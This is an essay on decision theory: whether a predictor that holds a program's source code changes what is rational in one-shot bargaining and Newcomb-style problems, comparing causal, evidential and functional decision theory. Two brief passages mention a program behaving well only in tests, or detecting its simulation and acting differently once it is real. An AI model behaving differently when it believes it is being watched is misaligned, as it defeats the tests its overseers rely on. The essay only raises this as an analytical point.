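# Whether a predictor that has an agent's source code changes what is rational in one-shot bargaining

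## The question and the terms it needs

Bargaining theory studies how two parties divide a gain that neither can get alone. Decision theory studies what a single party ought to choose, given its beliefs and wants. Both are relevant when one of the bargainers is a computer program. The other party may have the program's source code, the text that determines what the program does, and may use the code to predict the program's choice before making its own.

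Two players have one chance to split ten dollars. Each writes down a demand between 0 and 10. If the demands add up to ten or less, each player gets what it demanded and the rest disappears; otherwise, both get nothing. Loiseau and de Kerret (2016) give this game to students in *Exercise sheet 2*. Suppose one player is a program, and last night the other player, Ann, got a copy, ran it, and saw it demand 6. This morning she wrote 4 on a slip of paper and folded it. Now the program runs for real.

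Ann's 4 can no longer change. But she wrote 4 only because of what the program does, and she would have written 5 for a program that demands 5. The *agent* is the party whose program the other side reads or runs, and the *predictor* is the party who forecasts the agent's choice from its code and acts on the forecast. Should a rational agent consider the link between its choice and the forecast, or only what its choice will cause?

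### Rules, evidence and standards

This question can mean different things, one of which is whether the predictor changes the rules of the game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds a move to an ordinary two-player game. One player may give up some payoff to simulate the other, which means running the other's program to see what it will do, and then play the best reply. This is a new game, and it can have a new solution even if nobody changes their view of rationality. For instance, if simulating adds to the player's payoff instead of reducing it, the player who can simulate always does. The simulated player is then in the position of someone who makes a commitment, which means removing some of one's own later options in a way the other side can see.

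They may instead be asking whether the agent's evidence has changed. An agent that knows Ann has run its program knows that, whatever it demands, she has probably written the remainder on the folded slip. It had no such information when Ann was a stranger guessing.

The dispute may instead be about the standard of rational choice, the rule by which an agent with given options and beliefs should rank those options. Philosophers' real disagreement is about this standard, but it is easy to mistake a difference in the rules of the game for a difference in the standard. Suppose the agent's owner picked the program last week, knowing that Ann would run it. The owner's choice then causes Ann's demand in the ordinary sense, so a theorist who cares only about effects will advise the owner to pick a program that demands more than half. That argument does not apply to what the agent should do this morning,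 when the slip is already folded.

### Bargaining problems and games

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the classical definition, in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) represents this as a set of points and one special point, the disagreement outcome. Each point in the set gives the two players' utilities from a possible agreement, where a utility is a number for how much a player wants an outcome. The disagreement outcome gives their utilities if they reach no agreement. With the ten dollars, and utility measured in dollars, the set holds every pair of non-negative amounts that add up to ten or less, and the disagreement outcome is (0, 0). The problem is one-shot if there are no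 later rounds, so neither side can punish, repay or build a reputation.

Nash's solution picks the agreement with the largest product of the two bargainers' gains over what they would get without a deal. For ten dollars that is five each, since 5 × 5 is 25 and 6 × 4 is 24. But Nash assumes that the bargainers are equally skilled and that each knows the other's tastes. Knowing someone's tastes is much less than knowing what they will do, and the assumption of equal skill looks doubtful when only one side has the other's code. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950) also describes a different approach, which is to model the negotiation as a game of separate moves and ask what each player would do. The game with the slips of paper is a model of this sort.

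Analysis of such games relies mostly on two concepts, best response and Nash equilibrium, and Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define the second in terms of the first. A best response is the choice that pays a player most, given what the other player does. Against a demand of 4, the best response is 6, because a demand of 5 gets a dollar less and a demand of 7 gets nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Every pair of demands that adds up to ten qualifies, including (6, 4), (5, 5) and (9, 1). Even (10, 10) qualifies, though both players get nothing, because neither can do better by changing only its own demand. The concept identifies stable outcomes but does not explain how players would arrive at one of them, which is a large gap in a game with so many equilibria.

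Dominance is a stronger notion. One act dominates another if it pays more whatever the other side does. (A weaker version asks only that it never pay less and sometimes pay more.) Osborne and Rubinstein's table for the Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant act:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **Agent defects** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent's payoff comes first in each cell. Defecting gives the agent one more in either column, so it dominates, although both players prefer (6, 6) to (1, 1). In the ten-dollar game, dominance rules out almost no demands, because every demand above zero is the unique best response to some demand by the other player, so nothing dominates it.

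Everyone agrees that dominance arguments fail when the act influences the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely. The disagreement is about cases where the act is a sign of the state but does not influence it.

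A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible observation, and it may include random choices. Suppose the agent will see Ann's slip before it chooses, and the number on the slip is either 4 or 6. The policy "demand whatever is left" gets the agent 6 in the first case and 4 in the second. The policy "always demand 6" gets it 6 and 0. The first policy is better, as long as Ann's number does not depend on the agent's policy. If Ann reads the policy before writing the number, the two policies have to be compared again, because her number may depend on which one she reads.

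### Two formulas for expected utility

An agent that is unsure what will happen can rank its acts by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The difficulty is which probability to use. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write out the two main answers for a single choice. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome $o$ given that the agent performs act $a$:

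$$V(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

Causal decision theory uses the probability of the outcome if something set the act to $a$ from outside:

$$U(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(o)$$

The symbol $\mathrm{do}(a)$ stands for an intervention that sets the act to $a$. In a graph with arrows from causes to effects, the intervention removes every arrow that leads into the act. The act keeps its effects but is no longer evidence about its causes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that, in a prediction case, this removes the link through which the agent could learn about the forecast from the act.

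Everitt and colleagues also show exactly where the formulas part. Let $s$ be a state of the world that the act does not affect, such as the number on Ann's slip. Then

$$P(o \mid a)=\sum_{s} P(o \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a), \qquad P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_{s} P(o \mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The only difference is $P(s \mid a)$ against $P(s)$. If the act carries no news about the state, the two theories agree.

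When an agent's action is evidence about what its opponent will do, evidential and causal decision theory can disagree sharply. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who takes the same action as the agent 90% of the time. With the payoffs in the table above, the evidential value of cooperating is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, and the value of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so an evidential agent cooperates. A causal agent starts from some fixed probability $p$ that the opponent cooperates. Cooperating is then worth $6p$ and defecting is worth $7p + (1-p) = 6p + 1$, so a causal agent defects because defecting is worth exactly one more whatever $p$ is.

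Causal decision theorists object that the first calculation rewards the agent for producing good signs. They argue that an act under the agent's control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the act cannot affect. Evidential decision theorists reply that if the act is more likely in some states than in others, it is information about the state, and ignoring information is odd. Everitt and colleagues give an example that makes this reply harder to accept. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone offers the agent a kitten to stroke. Stroking it is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people do it more often, so stroking can score worse than refusing under the evidential formula, a result most people find silly.

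Functional decision theory is meant to recommend both cooperating in the dilemma and stroking the kitten. A causal agent intervenes on its physical act. Under the proposal in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the agent instead intervenes on the output of its decision function, and therefore on every place where someone runs that function or accurately predicts it. That includes a predictor with the source code but not the parasite. The theory needs an account of what would follow if a fixed piece of mathematics had a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that no fully satisfactory one exists.

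### From source code to a prediction

A predictor with the code can work out what the program will do in two basic ways. The first is to run the program on the input it expects the program to receive. If the program is deterministic and the predictor has guessed the input correctly, the real run will give the same output. The second is to prove how the program will act. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a procedure that searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will act in a given way. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, finding a proof guarantees the behaviour. Failing to find one guarantees very little, since the proof might be longer than the limit.

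Duclaux and colleagues call the two methods "two sides of the same coin", because a completed run is itself a proof of what the program does on that input. But a run covers only one input, while a proof can cover all of them, for example by showing that the agent never demands more than 6, whatever message it receives. A predictor can also read the code and judge what it will do, which is less rigorous and gives no guarantee. Predictions made this way can still be good. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where language models write programs that take the opponent's code as input, the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code.

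None of these methods works on every program. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can decide whether a program will eventually stop. A course text from the University of Illinois explains why with a program called "paradox", which runs the supposed procedure on itself and then does the opposite, looping forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "loops", so either verdict is wrong. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, and the article *Rice's Theorem* concludes that in general the best one can do is run the program. But these theorems only rule out a method that works for all programs, and a predictor usually needs to predict just one. A five-line program that always demands 5 is easy to predict, and if the agent must answer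 within a minute, the predictor can run a copy of it for a minute.

A more practical problem arises when both sides try to predict each other. If each program runs the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever answers. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that in some games mutual prediction would fail even with unlimited computing power. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If two deterministic programs had perfect forecasts of each other, no pair of choices would be consistent, because whichever program was about to lose would switch.

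There are ways to avoid an infinite regress when programs predict each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives conditions under which programs that simulate each other stop with probability one; roughly, each nested simulation must carry a smaller counter than the one that started it. Programs that look for proofs face what *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as an apparent infinite regress, each waiting to prove something about the other, yet some of them cooperate. The study of program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium between programs that read each other, covers such cases. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use an imaginary oracle that answers questions about the probability of a program's output and may answer at random in borderline cases. They prove that causal decision theorists who consult it play a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, so mutual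 prediction alone does not lead causal reasoners to outcomes beyond that game's Nash equilibria.

Randomness can also defeat a predictor that has all of the agent's source code. If the agent flips a fair coin after the predictor has made its forecast, the predictor can learn only the odds from the code, and in Matching Pennies it wins half the time. But many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, and a predictor that has that value can reproduce every one. Kovařík and colleagues assume a simulator that learns the action the other player will actually take, even when that player randomises.

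The code the predictor has may differ from the code the agent runs when it acts. An owner may publish only part of the code, or let others query the program without seeing how it works. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail cases, the agent can rewrite itself after a researcher has taken its original source, so the researcher must also predict how it will rewrite itself. A program that can distinguish a test from a real interaction can also behave well only in the test, a possibility that Kovařík and colleagues exclude by assumption.

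These limits make predictors fallible, but the theories can disagree even when the predictor is imperfect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if the opponent matches the agent's act with probability $q$, cooperating has an evidential value of $6q$ and defecting has $7 - 6q$. Cooperating has the higher evidential value when $q$ exceeds 7/12, or about 58%. Causal decision theory recommends defecting at every value of $q$, including 1.

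## Newcomb's problem: a prediction made by running the agent's program

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this disagreement in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a predictor forecast its choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nobody can change what is in the box now.

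Nozick did not explain how the predictor foresees the agent's choice. If the agent is a program, the predictor can run a copy of it beforehand on the same description of the boxes that the agent will get. It fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. The predictor has no stake in the result and follows a fixed rule, so there is no bargain to strike and no equilibrium to look for. Any remaining disagreement is about how the agent should choose.

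### The two calculations

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let $R$ be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Evidential decision theory values the two acts at

$$V(\text{one})=1{,}000{,}000\,R, \qquad V(\text{both})=1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-R).$$

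If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing is $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy, $R$, is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory uses the agent's own probability $p$ that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$. The difference is exactly $1,000 in favor of two-boxing, regardless of $R$. Nozick illustrated this with an imagined friend who can see into the opaque box and who, whatever it contains, hopes the agent takes both.

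Nozick thought people would disagree only about near-perfect predictors, and that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate. Neal (2026) doubts this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Neal also describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice, and that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the prize in the opaque box, compared with 17% of two-boxers. Of the 40, 65% took one box. But the program didn't exist and the prize was worth about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence about what people would do for a million.

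In the evidential calculation, $R$ must be the agent's own probability given everything else it knows. Neal discusses a story about a game-show contestant who is a philosophy graduate student, and the oracle asked her only about that. If she knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She then learns nothing new from her choice, so evidential decision theory also advises her to take both.

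A program that can read its own code may have a worse version of this problem. If it is certain that it will take both boxes, it cannot calculate the probability of a full box given that it takes only one box, because it assigns that act a probability of zero. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that an evidential agent with beliefs this extreme can end up doing anything. The figures above are therefore for an agent that is still uncertain what it will do.

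The problem also needs a rule for agents that randomise. If the predictor fills the box whenever the code makes one-boxing the more likely act, a program that one-boxes 51% of the time always gets the million and also gets the extra $1,000 on 49% of runs, for an average of $1,000,490. Nozick prevented this by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal reports another rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent one-boxes. Under Aaronson's rule, evidential decision theory still recommends one-boxing for certain, and causal decision theory still recommends two-boxing for certain.

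### The code as a common cause

The owner writes the agent's program. The predictor runs a copy of it and uses the result to decide what goes in the box. Later, the agent's machine runs the original, and the result is the agent's choice. The two runs agree because they use the same code, even though no signal passes between them.

In the causal graph of this problem, arrows run from the code to the prediction, from the prediction to the opaque box's contents, and from the code to the act. The contents and the act each have an arrow to the payoff, but no arrow connects them to each other. Someone who sees the agent reach for both boxes can still infer that the opaque one is probably empty, by reasoning back from the act to the code and then forward to the contents. This inference is sound, and causal decision theorists accept it.

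Causal decision theorists deny that the correlation between the act and the prediction should guide the choice. The causal formula deletes the arrow from the code to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the code or the box. The probability of a full box stays at $p$ for both acts, and taking the second box adds $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this surgery produces absurd hypotheticals. Suppose a causal agent faces a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. The agent will say that if it had taken one box, it would have left with nothing. But then the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends the agent's answer as ordinary English, because the box in front of it is empty, so it would have got nothing by taking only that box. He allows that when the predictor is very reliable, one can also read the conditional so that the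 agent would have got $1 million. I don't think a dispute about the meaning of "would" can settle what to do, and Schwarz himself suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about such conditionals.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers argue that their choice is the rational one because nearly all of them leave with a million dollars, while nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand.

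David Lewis, a causal decision theorist, used the taunt as the title of his 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", and replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. The two-boxer faced an empty box and got $1,000, the most anyone could get in that position. The one-boxer could have taken $1,001,000 because the box was full, but left $1,000 behind. On his view, the one-boxer is richer because of a better starting position, despite making the worse choice.

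Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad reasoning. A predictor could pay only agents who always choose the alphabetically first option, but that would not make alphabetical order a good basis for decisions. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to the act it expects, not to how the agent reasons, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They call such problems fair, but admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, a predictor that punishes everyone who acts the same way as a particular functional decision theorist also responds only to acts, yet it seems rigged against that theorist.

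Much of the disagreement depends on which agents are compared. Schwarz observes that two-boxers always do better among agents facing the same box contents, and that one-boxers do better only if the comparison includes their higher chance of facing a full box. He thinks the second comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, a question on which the two camps mostly agree. A causal agent that could bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction would do so, because the binding would cause the box to be full. With a 99% accurate predictor, this raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000.

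Under causal decision theory, the owner should write a one-boxing program, but the running program should take both boxes, a split that also arose with Ann's folded slip. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if, by its own standards, agents should stop using it. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, agree that the theory has this result but don't consider it a flaw.

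### Predicting from population categories

Neal tries to break the deadlock by asking how a real predictor could work. Suppose it sorts people into categories and has secretly tested a sample from each to learn how often its members take one box. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% one-box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, well above the 50.05% threshold. Such a predictor would require only a survey, a lot of money and some dishonesty.

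Neal argues that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and starts from the smoking lesion problem, which has the same structure as the parasite and the kitten. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Yet if smoking is worth $1,000 to them and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, the evidential calculation can be identical to the one for Newcomb's problem except for the labels.

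Evidential decision theorists usually answer with the "tickle defence": someone who feels the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and going on to smoke adds no more. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone has the same craving and the same beliefs, and the lesion works by influencing which decision rule people follow. The craving then no longer indicates who has the lesion. Neal still thinks people should smoke, but concedes that this is an intuition and that an evidential decision theorist might not share it.

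In an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. It fills every box if most of the population would one-box, and otherwise fills none. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who considers themselves typical, and thought the two equally likely beforehand, should be 80% confident of a full box after choosing one box, so the evidential calculation favours one-boxing. But everyone's box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "Why aren't you rich?" objection to two-boxing fails.

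Neal thinks the ordinary problem has the same structure when the predictor forecasts from categories, but with more complicated causes. The predictor might use church membership, library records or bowling scores, each of which has some obscure connection with how people reason. If the agent knew the exact connection, it should take both boxes. This holds for every possible connection, so Neal concludes that the agent should also take both boxes when it does not know which connection is real.

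Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, rejects that last inference because the agent's act is evidence about the box before the agent learns the details, but not afterwards. The two problems may therefore have different answers. To assume they must have the same answer is to assume that evidence without causal influence doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute. Ahmed's reply seems right as a matter of logic. Neal's cases make evidential decision theory's advice look strange, but they do not refute the theory.

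They also carry over imperfectly to a predictor with source code. If an owner rewrites one program so that it one-boxes, a predictor that reads the new code will fill the box, but the rewrite will not change what a predictor that relies on categories puts in it. Neal sets programs aside as a different problem, because a predictor can duplicate them, and recommends one-boxing when the prediction comes from a simulation so detailed that the agent might be the simulation.

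### What a policy-maker would choose

The central quantity in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) is how much the prediction responds to the agent's way of deciding. The paper uses a structural-equation model, in which each variable has an equation stating what causes it. The agent's decision theory is one of the variables. It influences the act and may also influence the prediction directly, for instance because the predictor can detect signs of how the agent thinks.

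Sjölander compares theories by the average payoff that would result if a policy-maker imposed one of them on the whole population. Assume that agents have accurate beliefs, and that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to one-box. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which imposing causal rather than evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. Causal agents gain the $1,000 in the transparent box and lose the million with additional probability $\Delta$, so

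$$\text{causal average}-\text{evidential average}=1{,}000-1{,}000{,}000\,\Delta.$$

Causal decision theory does better only if $\Delta$ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, imposing a decision theory on the agent changes none of these, so $\Delta$ is zero and causal decision theory earns $1,000 more on average. If the predictor reads source code and is right 99% of the time about either kind of program, $\Delta$ is 0.98 and causal decision theory earns $979,000 less on average.

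A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because the policy-maker, like the program's owner, acts before the prediction, so the choice of theory causally affects what is in the box. The measure does not settle what an agent should do once the box is in front of it. But the program that does best can differ between two predictors with the same accuracy, so accuracy alone is not enough to identify it. By the same measure, causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem, where an agent's theory affects its payoff only through its act. A policy-maker would therefore want people to smoke in that problem and to one-box against a predictor who reads their code.

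### One node for the program's output

*Functional Decision Theory* aims to give the agent itself that pair of answers at the moment of choice. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defend the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). They add a node to the graph for the output of the agent's decision procedure on its present input. This node stands for a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, and has arrows to both the act and the prediction.

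The agent evaluates one-boxing by setting this node to "one box" and following its arrows to the agent's action and the predictor's prediction. The agent takes one box, and the predictor, who works out the same output with 99% accuracy, has probably filled it, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting the node to "both boxes" gives an expected $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, the node has an arrow to smoking but none to cancer, because the lesion does not result from a prediction of anyone's decision. Changing the output does not change the risk of cancer, so the agent smokes.

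None of this requires an effect that travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 for the sum above, the other will too, although neither affects the other. They think it makes no sense to imagine one calculator's answer changing while the other's stays the same. In their view, the causal agent makes this mistake when it imagines changing its act but not the prediction.

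One objection is that a functional decision theorist who knows it will one-box is also nearly sure that the box is full, so it should take the other $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could take both only if its decision procedure had a different output, and then the predictor would probably have left the box empty. They reject the dominance argument for the same reason. Two-boxing dominates if the prediction stays fixed while the act changes, but the theories disagree about whether to hold it fixed.

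### What counts as the same program

Applying the theory requires determining which things depend on the program's output. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is often no fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" there, but the same algorithm in different notation if it means "positive". The physical processes alone do not determine which interpretation is correct. Under sufficiently loose rules of interpretation, part of the US economy might implement the agent's algorithm, and the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

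The theory is easiest to apply when the predictor copies the file. The same output makes the agent's machine take one box and makes the predictor fill the box, so the way both sides use the output gives it an interpretation. This helps less when the predictor has rewritten the program in another language, or has only read the code and formed an opinion. Yudkowsky and Soares require only an accurate representation of the decision procedure, but they do not say how accurate it must be or what makes something a representation.

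MacAskill also points out that many predictors don't run the agent's program or anything like it. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend two-boxing. Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on a draft, suggested that the theory's defenders could accept this. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its forecast. But Sjölander's result gives a reason to think it should, because a one-boxing program earns its owner $1,000 less than a two-boxing one if changing how the agent decides would leave the forecast unchanged.

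MacAskill raises a related objection about cases between a lesion and a predictor. He imagines a physical process that gradually becomes more like an agent making forecasts. At some point a tiny change would switch the theory's advice from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible. The switch is less troubling if dependence comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. One-boxing becomes the better choice once the program's output shifts the probability of a full box by more than 0.001, and at that point the two acts are worth almost the same. The theory lacks a way to measure the degree of dependence.

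Schwarz illustrates how far the dependence might reach. Someone is sure that having children would make them miserable, but has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, this person would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory tells them to have children. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their node covers only a particular set of beliefs and observations, which father and child are unlikely to share exactly. That reply weakens the objection, but it also makes it harder to say that the node covers a predictor whose model of the agent is only approximate.

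### Supposing that the program outputs something else

If the program is deterministic and one-boxes on this input, then the statement "this program outputs 'both boxes' on this input" is mathematically false, and anyone with the code and enough time can prove that it is false. Functional decision theory still requires the agent to consider what would happen if the statement were true.

Schwarz doubts that the question has a usable answer. Mathematicians suppose something impossible in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. On that model, if the program took both boxes, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million. An agent's probabilities also become incoherent if it supposes something that basic arithmetic refutes while keeping its confidence in that arithmetic. It is also unclear what else should change, such as whether the program would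 still give its usual answers to other problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. People reason sensibly about mathematical statements without knowing whether those statements are true, and an agent needs to answer only a narrow question, such as how this predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares propose giving the agent a graph of these dependencies, as causal decision theorists give it a graph of causes. But they admit that nobody knows how to build such a graph in general, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The comparison with unproved statements helps only while the agent is unsure of its output. Their example agent is almost certain that it will one-box, and still has to consider what would follow if it did not.

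Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is an ordinary claim that might have been true or false. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor forecasts the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently.

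When the predictor works from source code, the agent can avoid this objection by supposing that the file contained different code before the predictor copied it. The predictor would then have read the different code, and the familiar figures of $990,000 and $11,000 follow from ordinary causes, without supposing anything mathematically impossible. But this supposition describes the owner's choice last week, and a causal decision theorist will answer that a program already running cannot choose which file the predictor read.

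## An agent that may itself be the simulation

A program that is already running cannot choose which file the predictor read. But if the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the program, the copy also makes a choice, and does so before the opaque box is filled. The copy and the original receive the same input, and nothing in it shows whether the program reading it is inside the predictor's machine, so the original cannot rule out being the copy.

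Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), and Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), independently argued that an agent unsure whether it is the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. If it is the simulation, its choice determines whether the predictor puts in the million.

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which of several indistinguishable instances one is. Let $s$ be the agent's probability that it is the simulation. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 with probability $s$ and gives up $1,000 with probability $1-s$, so causal decision theory values the two acts at a difference of

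$$U(\text{one})-U(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000\,s-1{,}000\,(1-s)=1{,}001{,}000\,s-1{,}000.$$

If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing has an expected payoff $499,500 higher than two-boxing. The difference is zero when the probability of being the simulation, $s$, is $1/1{,}001$, so an agent that thinks there is even a 0.1% chance that it is the simulation should take one box.

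The dominance argument for two-boxing fails here because it holds only for the original. For the simulation, one-boxing is better whatever the other instance does. The appeal to Nozick's friend, who can see into the opaque box, is also weaker. Neal (2006) points out that the agent may be in a simulation that does not include the friend, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking one box.

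Evidential decision theory also favors one-boxing. In a 2026 article, Neal calculates that it does so by $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, about twice the causal figure when the predictor is nearly perfect. The figures differ because there are two instances of the agent. The causal calculation counts only the effects of one instance's choice, while the evidential calculation also counts the gain expected because the other instance has probably chosen the same way.

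The argument requires that the agent be unable to tell which of the two instances it is. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, notes that a simulation would not serve its purpose if the agent knew whether it was in one. For example, a program that could recognize the simulation from the machine's clock could take one box there and both boxes afterwards, and receive $1,001,000.

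Treutlein adds that this uncertainty makes an agent reason in a more "updateless" way, because it doesn't yet know its own position. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor tosses a fair coin, and on tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it simulates the agent being told that the coin landed tails, and pays the agent $10,000 if the simulation hands over the $100. An agent that believes the coin landed tails has no causal reason to pay. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* also concludes that a causal agent that reasons this way pays, but concedes that the idea rests on several assumptions.

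### Whether accurate prediction needs a simulation

Aaronson and Neal both had human agents in mind, so they had to argue that the predictor runs a simulation at all. Aaronson argues that a person could base the choice on anything. Someone might think of a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, count 27 letters in the names, and take one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that can reliably foresee this choice could foresee anything else about the person. Aaronson calls such a prediction "you-complete" and defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so any reliable predictor contains a second you by definition.

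The argument depends mostly on that definition, which readers of the post attacked. One objected that the predictor has to forecast only a single choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. A half-joking extension of this objection was that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Aaronson's later essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), keeps the claim that reliable prediction requires a copy, and describes the person and the copy as "tethered together" with common interests.

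Neal (2026) argues on more empirical grounds that only a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts and surroundings could predict their choice with 99.99% accuracy. A predictor can be right 80% of the time by sorting people into categories, but a nearly perfect one must also be right when the choice depends on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Since an agent facing a nearly perfect predictor may therefore be the simulation, causal decision theory recommends taking one box against that predictor and two against a realistic one. If this is correct, the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing at very high accuracy is no evidence against causal decision theory, because the theory gives the same advice.

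Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious and cannot tell from its thoughts that it is a simulation. Someone who thinks the simulation would be a "zombie", with the right behaviour but no experience, can reason that they are conscious and therefore not the simulation. Neal would treat a zombie simulation like prediction from categories, and take both boxes. But an accurate zombie would go through the same reasoning and announce the same conclusion.

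Neal doubts that the right answer must be the same for an artificial agent as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program make two conscious beings or one. Running the program on hardware that does every operation twice to catch errors raises the same puzzle. But the causal calculation needs only a probability of being the simulation, which a program can assign whether or not it is conscious. If its inputs are the same in both runs, it has no basis for assigning a different probability in each.

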